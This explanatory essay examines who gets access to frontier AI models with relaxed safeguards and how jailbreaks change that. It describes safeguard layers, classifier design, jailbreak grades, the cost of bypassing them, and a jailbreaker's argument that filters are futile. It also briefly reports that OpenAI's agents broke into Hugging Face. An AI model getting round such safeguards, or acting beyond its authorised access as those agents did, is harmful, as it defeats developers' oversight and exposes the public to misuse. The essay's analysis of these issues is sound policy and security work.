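# Who can use the full capabilities of frontier AI models, and how jailbreaks change that

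## What unrestricted access is and how its spread is measured

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run these models in data centres and sell access to them over the internet. Many of a frontier model's capabilities are dual use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help a company fix its products or help a criminal break into them. Developers therefore put safeguards around their strongest models. Safeguards are all the measures a developer uses to stop misuse: training the model to refuse harmful requests, automatic filters, account checks and monitoring.

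Unrestricted access is the use of a model's full capabilities in a domain, such as cybersecurity or biology, without refusals or blocks. Most people use frontier models only through their safeguards. Some users, including government testers and companies whose identity and purpose the developer has checked, get the same model with fewer safeguards. Others use a jailbreak to get past the safeguards without permission. Both groups gain full or partial unrestricted access. How many people have it is a separate question from how far ahead of everyone else it puts them.

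### One model under two names

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both run on the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported. They share one set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers. They differ in what Anthropic places around those weights.

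When a Fable user asks for help breaking into a computer system, the request is flagged by a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The same happens with most requests about biology and chemistry, and with suspected distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competitor. A Mythos user with cyber access who sends the same hacking request gets an answer from the full model. In Anthropic's own cyber evaluations, Fable made no progress on the tasks when it was set to block and nobody tried to get around the safeguards, while the company described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

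Anthropic lifts safeguards one domain at a time, so it makes little sense to ask who has "the full model" without naming a domain. Partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software, got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. The company planned the reverse for biologists, removing the biology and chemistry safeguards and keeping the cyber ones. A vaccine researcher in that programme would have unrestricted access in biology but the same access as the general public in cybersecurity.

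Price does not separate the two groups either. At launch, Anthropic charged both $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A token is a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the current pair in November, lists lower prices of $8 and $40 for both. Organisations now apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

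In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions ran without any handover to the weaker model, and Anthropic rated Fable's performance in those sessions as effectively equal to that of Mythos. But a count of sessions gives easy conversations the same weight as hard ones. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a software blog (paddo, 2026), highlights a more informative figure from Anthropic's results for the intermediate 5.1 versions. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, and Anthropic attributed the gap in a footnote to cyber safeguards acting on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The safeguards therefore reduce Fable's usefulness everywhere, apparently only slightly outside the guarded domains but almost completely inside them.

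Users of the same model can have different levels of access. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary, and the model refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

### The layers of safeguards, and what a jailbreak does to them

Anthropic lists four layers: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. Developers stack them because each one fails some of the time.

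Access controls determine who may use which model. They include the vetting for access to Mythos. They also allow a developer to withdraw a model from all users, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a US government order.

Safety training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. This layer has improved quickly. In tests made up of cyber jailbreak attempts, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past this layer, which is reasonable only because there are other layers behind it.

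Classifiers work from outside the model, during the conversation. In a recent design by Anthropic, a probe that needs very little compute screens all traffic. It checks the model's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. The probe passes exchanges that look suspicious to a more powerful classifier, which examines both the user's messages and the model's replies. Because the second classifier runs on only a fraction of the traffic, the whole system adds about 1% to computing costs.

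Where to set a classifier's boundary is a matter of judgment. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four bands:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a system with its owner's consent to find the weak points
- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find
- benign use, such as debugging

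Anthropic intends to block the top two bands entirely. This includes the penetration tester's request, because its text looks the same whether or not the owner has consented. Anthropic expects to go on blocking such work "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". It also blocks a large fraction of the low-risk band and some benign requests. These form the safety margin, which consists of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin on that model as much larger than in any earlier launch. A developer can change which requests are blocked after release, so the public can gain or lose access to capabilities without any change to the model. Anthropic has since updated Fable 5's biology classifier so that it blocks far fewer benign requests.

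Monitoring is the last layer, and it doesn't block requests as they happen. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to catch attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. Monitoring matters for the spread of access because someone who gets past the classifiers keeps that access only until the developer notices, whereas a vetted partner can make plans that rely on theirs.

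A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* distinguishes three grades. A minor jailbreak reaches only into the safety margin, where the blocked outputs were probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a single dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain. Only the universal kind comes close to unrestricted access as defined above. For example, a serious cyberattack involves a series of different tasks, and someone with a narrow jailbreak for one of them is still stuck at the next. A report that a model has been jailbroken is therefore almost no evidence about access unless the grade is known.

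Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely jailbreak-proof. Its stated aim is to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. On that account, who gets past the safeguards depends on who has enough money, time or skill.

### What the safeguards hold back

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, switched off the safeguards on three OpenAI models and tested them on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people or machines can practise attacks. AISI published the results on December 1, 2026.

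Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The range took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security authority, reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no planted weak path for the models to find. Each model's only objective was to gain administrative control over the research part of the network, and it received no human help.

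GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the median was 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run overall took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

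Several of the test's conditions favoured the attacker. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, was watching or responding. One of the protections built into Windows was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. On the other hand, the models could have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a skilled person steering the agent. The test doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into any company for $168, but AISI judges that it supports OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating of both Astra models. OpenAI applies that rating to a model that can, without human intervention, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world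 systems, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on, as in public deployment. This makes them useful for studying access. Many people can already use GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, and the test gives an idea of what the safeguards keep from them. Without safeguards, the running cost was a few hundred dollars, which would stop very few companies and not many criminals, so for this task, at least, permission limited access more than money did.

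### Permission, and the means to use it

However, besides permission, AISI had a team of specialists, a prepared environment and the software that lets a model act on a network for days at a time. A person who obtained the same model would have to find all of this elsewhere.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which is whether a developer makes a system available and to whom, from access, which is whether people have the practical means to use what is available. It divides access along three axes.

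The first is resourcing, the infrastructure and money needed to run a system. Their best examples are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so that the user controls the safeguards. Running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware took at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before servers and electricity. The processors for DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, cost $256,000. Renting computers is often easier, and smaller, less capable versions of DeepSeek's models run on a personal computer. With a closed model such as GPT-4, the developer bore the hardware costs and billed by the token. The price of the processors for DeepSeek v3 would pay for about 1,500 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's test. Users who download an open-weight model don't need the developer's permission but may need expensive hardware, while users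 of a hosted frontier model need permission but not the hardware.

Technical usability, the second axis, is whether people can operate the system. It depends on the interface, the programming tools, restrictions by age or country, and the skill the work requires. A chat window lets people with no technical training use a model they could not install themselves. In its work on jailbreaks, Anthropic distinguishes expertise in handling language models from expertise in the domain itself. A jailbreak may be trivial to use and still produce output that only a security professional can judge to be useful or not.

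The third axis, utility, is whether a given population benefits from what it can access. Solaiman and colleagues consider a model's languages, the types of input it takes, the length of text it accepts and its knowledge cutoff date. DeepSeek v3 was more likely than Llama 3.1 to be useful to an Amharic speaker, because it listed Amharic and Llama 3.1's list of eight languages did not include it.

Solaiman and colleagues stress that better access on any of these axes helps harmful users as well as harmless ones. A jailbreak changes only permission. The user still has to pay for computing time and needs the judgment to tell a real software flaw from a false alarm. The same is true of users with official permission, so a small hospital with Mythos but no security staff might get less out of it than a bank gets out of Fable.

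### Breadth and gap

Two measures help describe how access is spread. Breadth is the share of actors who have full access in a given domain. Gap is how far the best-placed actors are ahead of the rest. Neither is good or bad in itself. For example, greater breadth gives full access to more defenders and more attackers.

An invented example shows how they behave. Suppose 1,000 actors are interested in a model's cyber capabilities. The developer has vetted 10 of them and given them full access. Of the others, 90 can each spend $20,000 and 900 can each spend $100. Full access provides 100 points of capability, and the public version provides 40. Assume also that any jailbreak is universal, that it doesn't reduce the model's ability, and that each user must pay for it separately.

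| Invented example | No jailbreak | Jailbreak costs $10,000 | Jailbreak costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors with full access | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Breadth | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Gap between the vetted and the average unvetted actor | 60 points | about 55 points | 0 |
| Gap between richer and poorer unvetted actors | 0 | 60 points | 0 |

The results in the outer columns are as expected. Without a jailbreak, a small vetted group is ahead and everyone else is equally far behind. The group's advantage disappears when a jailbreak takes very few resources.

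In the middle column, nine actors in ten have the same access as before the jailbreak, although the tenfold rise in breadth, taken alone, could be read as a more even spread. The vetted group's lead over the average outsider has hardly changed, and a 60-point gap has opened among outsiders who used to have equal access. Money, which had no bearing on access before, now determines which side of that gap an outsider is on. Whether access is more equal than in the first column depends on which comparison one cares about.

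The gap can also change while breadth stays the same, so a measure that only counts the people with access would miss the change. If the developer gives its 10 partners a new 150-point model and leaves the public version at 40, breadth remains at 1% but the partners' lead grows from 60 points to 110.

Running costs also affect the last column. An actor with $100 who spends $50 on the jailbreak has $50 left, which is about the cost of the single fastest run in AISI's test and less than a third of the median cost. If full access has to include enough money for one median run, the 900 poorer actors are excluded again and breadth falls from 100% to 10%, the same as when the jailbreak cost $10,000. The richer unvetted actors could each afford 59 median runs even after paying $10,000 for a jailbreak. The barrier for the poorer actors may not last, given that the median cost fell from $429 to $168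 between one Astra model and the next. Another fall in the same proportion would bring it to about $66, still slightly more than the $50 they have left.

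## Who is given less restricted models

Most official routes to a frontier model with fewer safeguards are cybersecurity programmes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run one and check applicants before relaxing any safeguards, an arrangement called vetted access. The developers' employees, government testers, military customers, ordinary subscribers and free users get their level of access without applying.

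The table ranks these groups roughly by how much they can unlock. The ranking is least certain for military customers, because little is public about the terms of classified contracts.

| Group | What they can use in cybersecurity | Who decides | Published numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own staff | New models before release, and specialised cyber models | The developer | None |
| Government testers | Models with safeguards off, for evaluation | The developer; US testing is voluntary | Two institutes named |
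| Defence and intelligence customers | Depends on the contract | The developer and the government | Gemini offered to 3 million US personnel for unclassified work |
| Vetted organisations | Up to authorised attacks on their own systems | The developer, with the US government for Anthropic's top tier | About 200 (Anthropic, June); more than 650 (Google, September) |
| Verified individuals | Defensive work with fewer blocks | The developer | "Thousands" planned by OpenAI in April |
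| Paying subscribers | Standard safeguards, with the right to apply for more | The developer | None |
| Free users | Standard safeguards, without the right to apply | The developer | None |

### Staff and government testers

Employees get a new model first, both to test it and to use it in their work. Once GPT-5.6-Cyber, a security model, had finished training, OpenAI's staff began using it on real software. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that they found two previously unknown flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system. Google was already using Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber on the code of Chrome, Android and YouTube when it announced the model in July and reserved it for governments and trusted partners, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash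 Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*.

This head start can last for weeks. In early August OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because it had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported its release about a month later. Internal use also has risks. At the time of the delay, OpenAI was still investigating how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026). None of these announcements gives the number of employees who can use such models.

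Government testers also get less restricted models. In April OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier specialised model, to AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) announced this two days after the company unveiled the model and told reporters it was not yet offering it to US government agencies (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*). AISI later tested the Astra models with the safeguards switched off, which was closer to unrestricted access than anything the companies offer to customers.

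### Military customers and the Pentagon dispute

The largest official group is military, but there is no public evidence that most of its members face fewer restrictions than anyone else. Google Cloud (2025) announced in December that the US defence department would offer Gemini for Government to 3 million civilian and military personnel. The deal covered unclassified office work, and the product's distinguishing feature was its security certification. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* relays a report that Google has also signed a deal for classified operations, after Anthropic and then OpenAI had entered that market. The safeguards that apply to classified use are not public.

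Anthropic and the Pentagon have been fighting over a different kind of restriction, the limits a supplier sets on how a customer may use its product. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's request for assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

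The courts have disagreed so far. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

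The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That argument could apply well beyond this contract, because all the vetted programmes depend on the developer keeping control of the model so that it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. A customer who sees that control as a security risk would not be satisfied with any tier of access.

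The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because it sees a higher risk that someone will pass the capabilities on or repurpose them.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI reasoned in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that when a dual-use request doesn't reveal the user's intent, the developer can consider who the user is instead. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer interruptions, and security teams that needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

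In April OpenAI set out to expand the scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It added tiers and offered users in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued for objective criteria such as identity checks, so that the company would not have to decide arbitrarily who may defend themselves. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". But the initial release of the model went only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Of the 17 participants in the wider scheme that OpenAI named that week, eight were banks or asset managers.

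GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates three levels of access using one already published software flaw. By default, GPT-5.5 would not write a working attack on the flaw. For a verified user, it wrote one but would not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared an attack for use on live systems and used it to break into a local test service.

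In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for specialised work such as penetration testing. To measure what the tiers unlock, the company built a set of advanced requests, including requests to chain several flaws into one attack, and published how many each model completed.

| Model and access | Advanced cyber requests completed |
|---|---|
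| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue hardly changes the result because it removes only the outer filters. The model's safety training is intact, so it still refuses, and OpenAI had to train a separate model to change that. The test understates how much Blue helps with its intended uses, such as malware analysis and incident response, where the filters are often the obstacle. Still, it matters which tier of "trusted access" to an OpenAI model a researcher has. On this test, the difference between the tiers was 93 percentage points, while the difference between Blue and no vetting was half a point.

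Blue users get even less from the newest models. OpenAI's current help page lists GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with standard safeguards for Blue users and reduced refusals only for Red users. Blue users do get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The most permissive model on the list, GPT-6 Cyber, requires Red approval and then a further approval specific to that model.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for a subscription, verify their identity and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. A verified freelancer still gets the same GPT-6.2 Astra as any other subscriber, though OpenAI is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Red is for approved businesses, with occasional exceptions, and signing a contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee a place. The help page doesn't give membership numbers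 for either tier, so the best figures are still April's "thousands" and "hundreds", which described planned rather than actual membership.

### Anthropic's partners and verified users

Anthropic started with far fewer recipients. In April it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to the partners in Project Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) puts the number at around 40 organisations, at least two of them in the US federal government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives roughly 50 initial partners and says they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software.

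On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It chose them for the damage that an attack on them could do, and it estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favours large organisations. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, although 9to5Mac (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they include Samsung and NATO. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities, about a thousand times as many as it had given access.

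The company has since opened a much wider route. Its Cyber Verification Program, which used to cover only its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models, now includes Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

- Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and the checking of reported flaws. Organisations and individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.
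- Red Team Access adds penetration testing and the development of working attacks. It is for organisations only, with up to 75 users each. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
- Specialized Access adds authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users per organisation, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

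Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team, the employees who attack its systems to test them, needs proof of an established security programme, advance authorisation for each test, and professional certificates or some other record of its work. The company must also confirm that it runs background checks. By default Anthropic keeps records of how members use the models, and it can withdraw access at any time.

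Glasswing's members move into Specialized Access for the newer models without a new review. If 200 organisations each filled all 25 places, the top tier would have 5,000 users. Anthropic doesn't publish the actual number, or the number of people in the other two tiers. Even these users don't have fully unrestricted access, because Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and several other activities in every tier, and warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work.

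In April, Anthropic's access scheme was restrictive and OpenAI's was open. This has since reversed for independent researchers who want the strongest model. They can apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2 with relaxed safeguards for defensive work, but they have no normal route to GPT-6.2 Astra with reduced refusals.

### Google's head starts

Google's Fairwind Program opened on September 2. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) reported that it had more than 650 partners and gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. Partners get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a specialised model, and a tool that uses it to find and repair flaws. Google investigates each applicant's security history and ethical record, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Partners may give access only to their internal security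 teams and must track who uses it.

Google used the programme differently for Gemini 4 Carbon. On October 28, it announced the model as its strongest (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). A subset of cyber defenders got access first, and other Fairwind partners were to follow gradually (TrustList, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). Google gave no date for public access but promised it as soon as possible. On November 10, it opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

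The partners' exclusive access to Carbon therefore lasted 13 days. That helps defenders who can find and fix their worst security flaws within two weeks, but does little for those who need months. Early access also differs from access to a permissive model that the public never gets. Google still makes such models too. In late November, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* listed a separate "Gemini 4 Neon for cyber" beside the ordinary Neon model.

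### Indirect use, subscribers and free users

Many more people can benefit from a restricted model than have direct access to it. Since August, businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but can't send the model their own requests. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the product works this way because the riskiest behaviour happens when a user has direct access and can try to steer the model towards harm.

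OpenAI has a similar arrangement with firms such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. These firms use Daybreak models to protect their clients, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that only the firms have access to the models. A hospital without a security team may well get more from this than from a permissive model of its own, though it depends on the firm to decide which questions to ask.

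Ordinary subscribers get the standard safeguards, which permit much defensive work, including code review and patching known flaws. Besides access to the models, a subscription lets them apply for less restricted access. Anthropic excludes its Free plan from its verification programme, and OpenAI requires individual applicants to have a paid plan. A volunteer who maintains widely used software but has only a free account therefore has to start paying before either company will consider their application.

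### Biology

There is far less to report about who gets less restricted models for biology. There seem to be no public figures for how many researchers Anthropic's life-sciences programme has admitted. The company's Cyber Verification Program keeps the biology safeguards on in every tier, and Daybreak and Fairwind are also cybersecurity programmes.

### How the White House came to share the decision

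At first the developers chose the recipients. The US government's formal role began on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order was a scaled-back version of a draft he had rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that they were also to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. Under that framework, the government could have access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Alston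 & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that the order explicitly gives the government no power to require licences or permits for AI models.

On June 26, OpenAI announced that, at the Trump administration's request, only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 of these customers and that OpenAI did not name them. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Its own assessment was that the model did not cross its risk threshold. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic announced that the government had let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, two weeks after an export-control directive had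 led it to take the model offline.

That directive makes it hard to judge how voluntary OpenAI's cooperation was, because the government had just used it to force the best models of OpenAI's main rival off the market. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The restriction on Sol was temporary, and OpenAI now lists the model for general use.

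In July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) relayed a CNBC story in which two people familiar with the matter said the administration was dictating which companies could get new models through Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House said participation is voluntary. Both could be true if developers can stay out of the process but must accept the government's choices once they join. Constantin also linked the approvals to a programme called Gold Eagle, but that doesn't fit later descriptions. Gold Eagle is a voluntary clearinghouse for information about software flaws, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) treats it as separate from the framework for model access, which was still unfinished at the end of July.

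The companies' current documents describe a smaller government role than CNBC's sources did. Anthropic involves the government in every application for Specialized Access, but mentions no such review for the two lower tiers. OpenAI's help page says that OpenAI reviews all requests, and describes no government role. Google took part in the voluntary testing before Carbon's release. Companies have reasons to present themselves as in charge, and an informal government veto would not appear in these documents. Even for Specialized Access, Anthropic says only that it works "in collaboration with the US government", which doesn't specify who decides if the two disagree about an applicant.

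## Three views of what jailbreaks do to access

Every official route to a less restricted model requires approval, usually from the developer and sometimes from the government, but a jailbreak does not. People disagree about whether this makes access more dangerous or fairer.

Some think jailbreaks give dangerous capabilities to people who face no other barrier, and they want every developer to make jailbreaking harder. Others think safeguards mostly get in the way of honest users, and that jailbreaks or open-weight models make up for some of the unfairness. Still others think no filter can tell good users from bad ones from their messages alone, so access should depend on verified identity.

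### Making jailbreaks expensive everywhere

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) makes the most direct case for raising the cost of jailbreaking. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get past their safeguards.

The argument starts from the premise that models can already help people do serious harm. According to FAR.AI, people have used them to help plan terrorist attacks, design explosive devices and develop attacks on computer systems, and the possible harm grows as the models improve. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests, the British government's AISI reports that models went from completing 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 to completing 50%. On AISI's private set of biology questions, a model outscored biologists with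 PhDs for the first time in 2024, and later models have beaten them by a wide margin. The cyber figures are already out of date, since both Astra models can now take over a hardened network without help.

The next premise is that safeguards are the main barrier between these capabilities and someone who wants to misuse them. A vetted user has given the developer a name and agreed to conditions, and can lose access for breaking them, whereas someone with a jailbreak may not have given a name or agreed to anything. AISI, which searches for weaknesses in safeguards and helps developers fix them, gives a similar reason for this work. It says robust safeguards will be critical because AI could make high-stakes activities faster and more accessible.

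This premise is weaker than the first. AISI warns that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or a novice might be unable to use it. Someone who gets past a model's biology safeguards still needs a laboratory and the skill to work in one. The claim that nothing else holds people back is therefore closer to the truth for cyberattacks, which may require only a computer and some money, than for biological weapons.

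FAR.AI then argues that few determined attackers would give up after one model refused them. They would probably try several, and the outcome depends on whether they find one with weak safeguards before they lose patience or attract enough attention for security staff to catch them. Everyone's safety therefore depends heavily on the least protected frontier models that an attacker can reach.

Suppose three models are equally good at some harmful task, and getting past their safeguards costs $100, $5,000 and $50,000. An attacker who knows these prices will choose the $100 model. Making the $50,000 model ten times as expensive to break doesn't change what the attacker pays, but raising the cost of breaking the $100 model to $5,000 increases it fiftyfold. A developer acting alone can therefore protect its own model and reputation without making the public much safer.

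Real safeguards are at least as uneven as the ones in the example. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost of finding one varied more than a hundredfold between models. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models and none for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also found large differences between models, but it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. In biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. AISI stresses that other areas and other developers haven't all made such progress.

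The last premise is that developers with weak safeguards could fix them. Every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack that other companies already defend against, so developers could fix these weaknesses by spending money on engineering, without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. FAR.AI has turned the existing defences into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which governments could require when they buy AI models or use to decide which models most need testing.

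If all of this is right, every developer should raise the cost of a bypass, starting with those whose models are cheapest to break. FAR.AI doesn't claim this would make any model secure. Its testers held some attacks back, and its cost estimates assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, real expertise led to about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

The main difficulty is that FAR.AI's reasoning about weak models also applies to open-weight models, while the four it tested all run on servers their developers control. If an open-weight model is good enough for the attack, the attacker can use that, and the safeguards on Fable or Grok make no difference. Making jailbreaks harder protects people only against harms for which the hosted models are clearly better. That might still be a great deal of protection, depending on how far behind the open models are.

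### Opening up access

People who think safeguards are unfair tend to agree that honest users put up with refusals while determined attackers get around them. Otherwise, jailbreakers, security professionals and advocates of openness have different complaints, and only the jailbreakers favour jailbreaks.

**Pliny the Liberator**, also called Pliny the Prompter, is the pseudonym of a well-known jailbreaker. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024), Pliny gives several reasons for jailbreaking models. Pliny hates being told that something is forbidden and enjoys beating companies with far greater resources. Pliny also wants people to know what AI can really do and to see that content filters are "relatively fruitless endeavors". Jailbreaks also have everyday benefits, according to Pliny, such as better jokes, songs, and medical or financial analysis.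 In Pliny's view, removing the models' "chains" would serve freedom of information and might make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely.

Criticism of safeguards had become sharper by late 2025. The notes to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast interview with the jailbreakers Pliny and John V, describe guardrails as security theatre that punishes capability and does nothing for real safety. They also call it futile to lock models down when open models are close behind in capability, and place the real safety work in the physical world.

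Pliny's statements are mostly about freedom and the futility of trying to stop jailbreaks. They barely mention the banks and governments that officially get less restricted models, and they don't amount to a worked-out theory of fair distribution. One of Pliny's aims fits better with FAR.AI's position. Pliny told VentureBeat that responsible attacks on models are the best chance of finding harmful flaws and patching them, but each patch leaves the public with one fewer jailbreak. The claim of futility has also held up only partly. Pliny said in 2024 that no developer had fully patched one of their jailbreaks, but FAR.AI's automated attacks found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models it tested in 2026.

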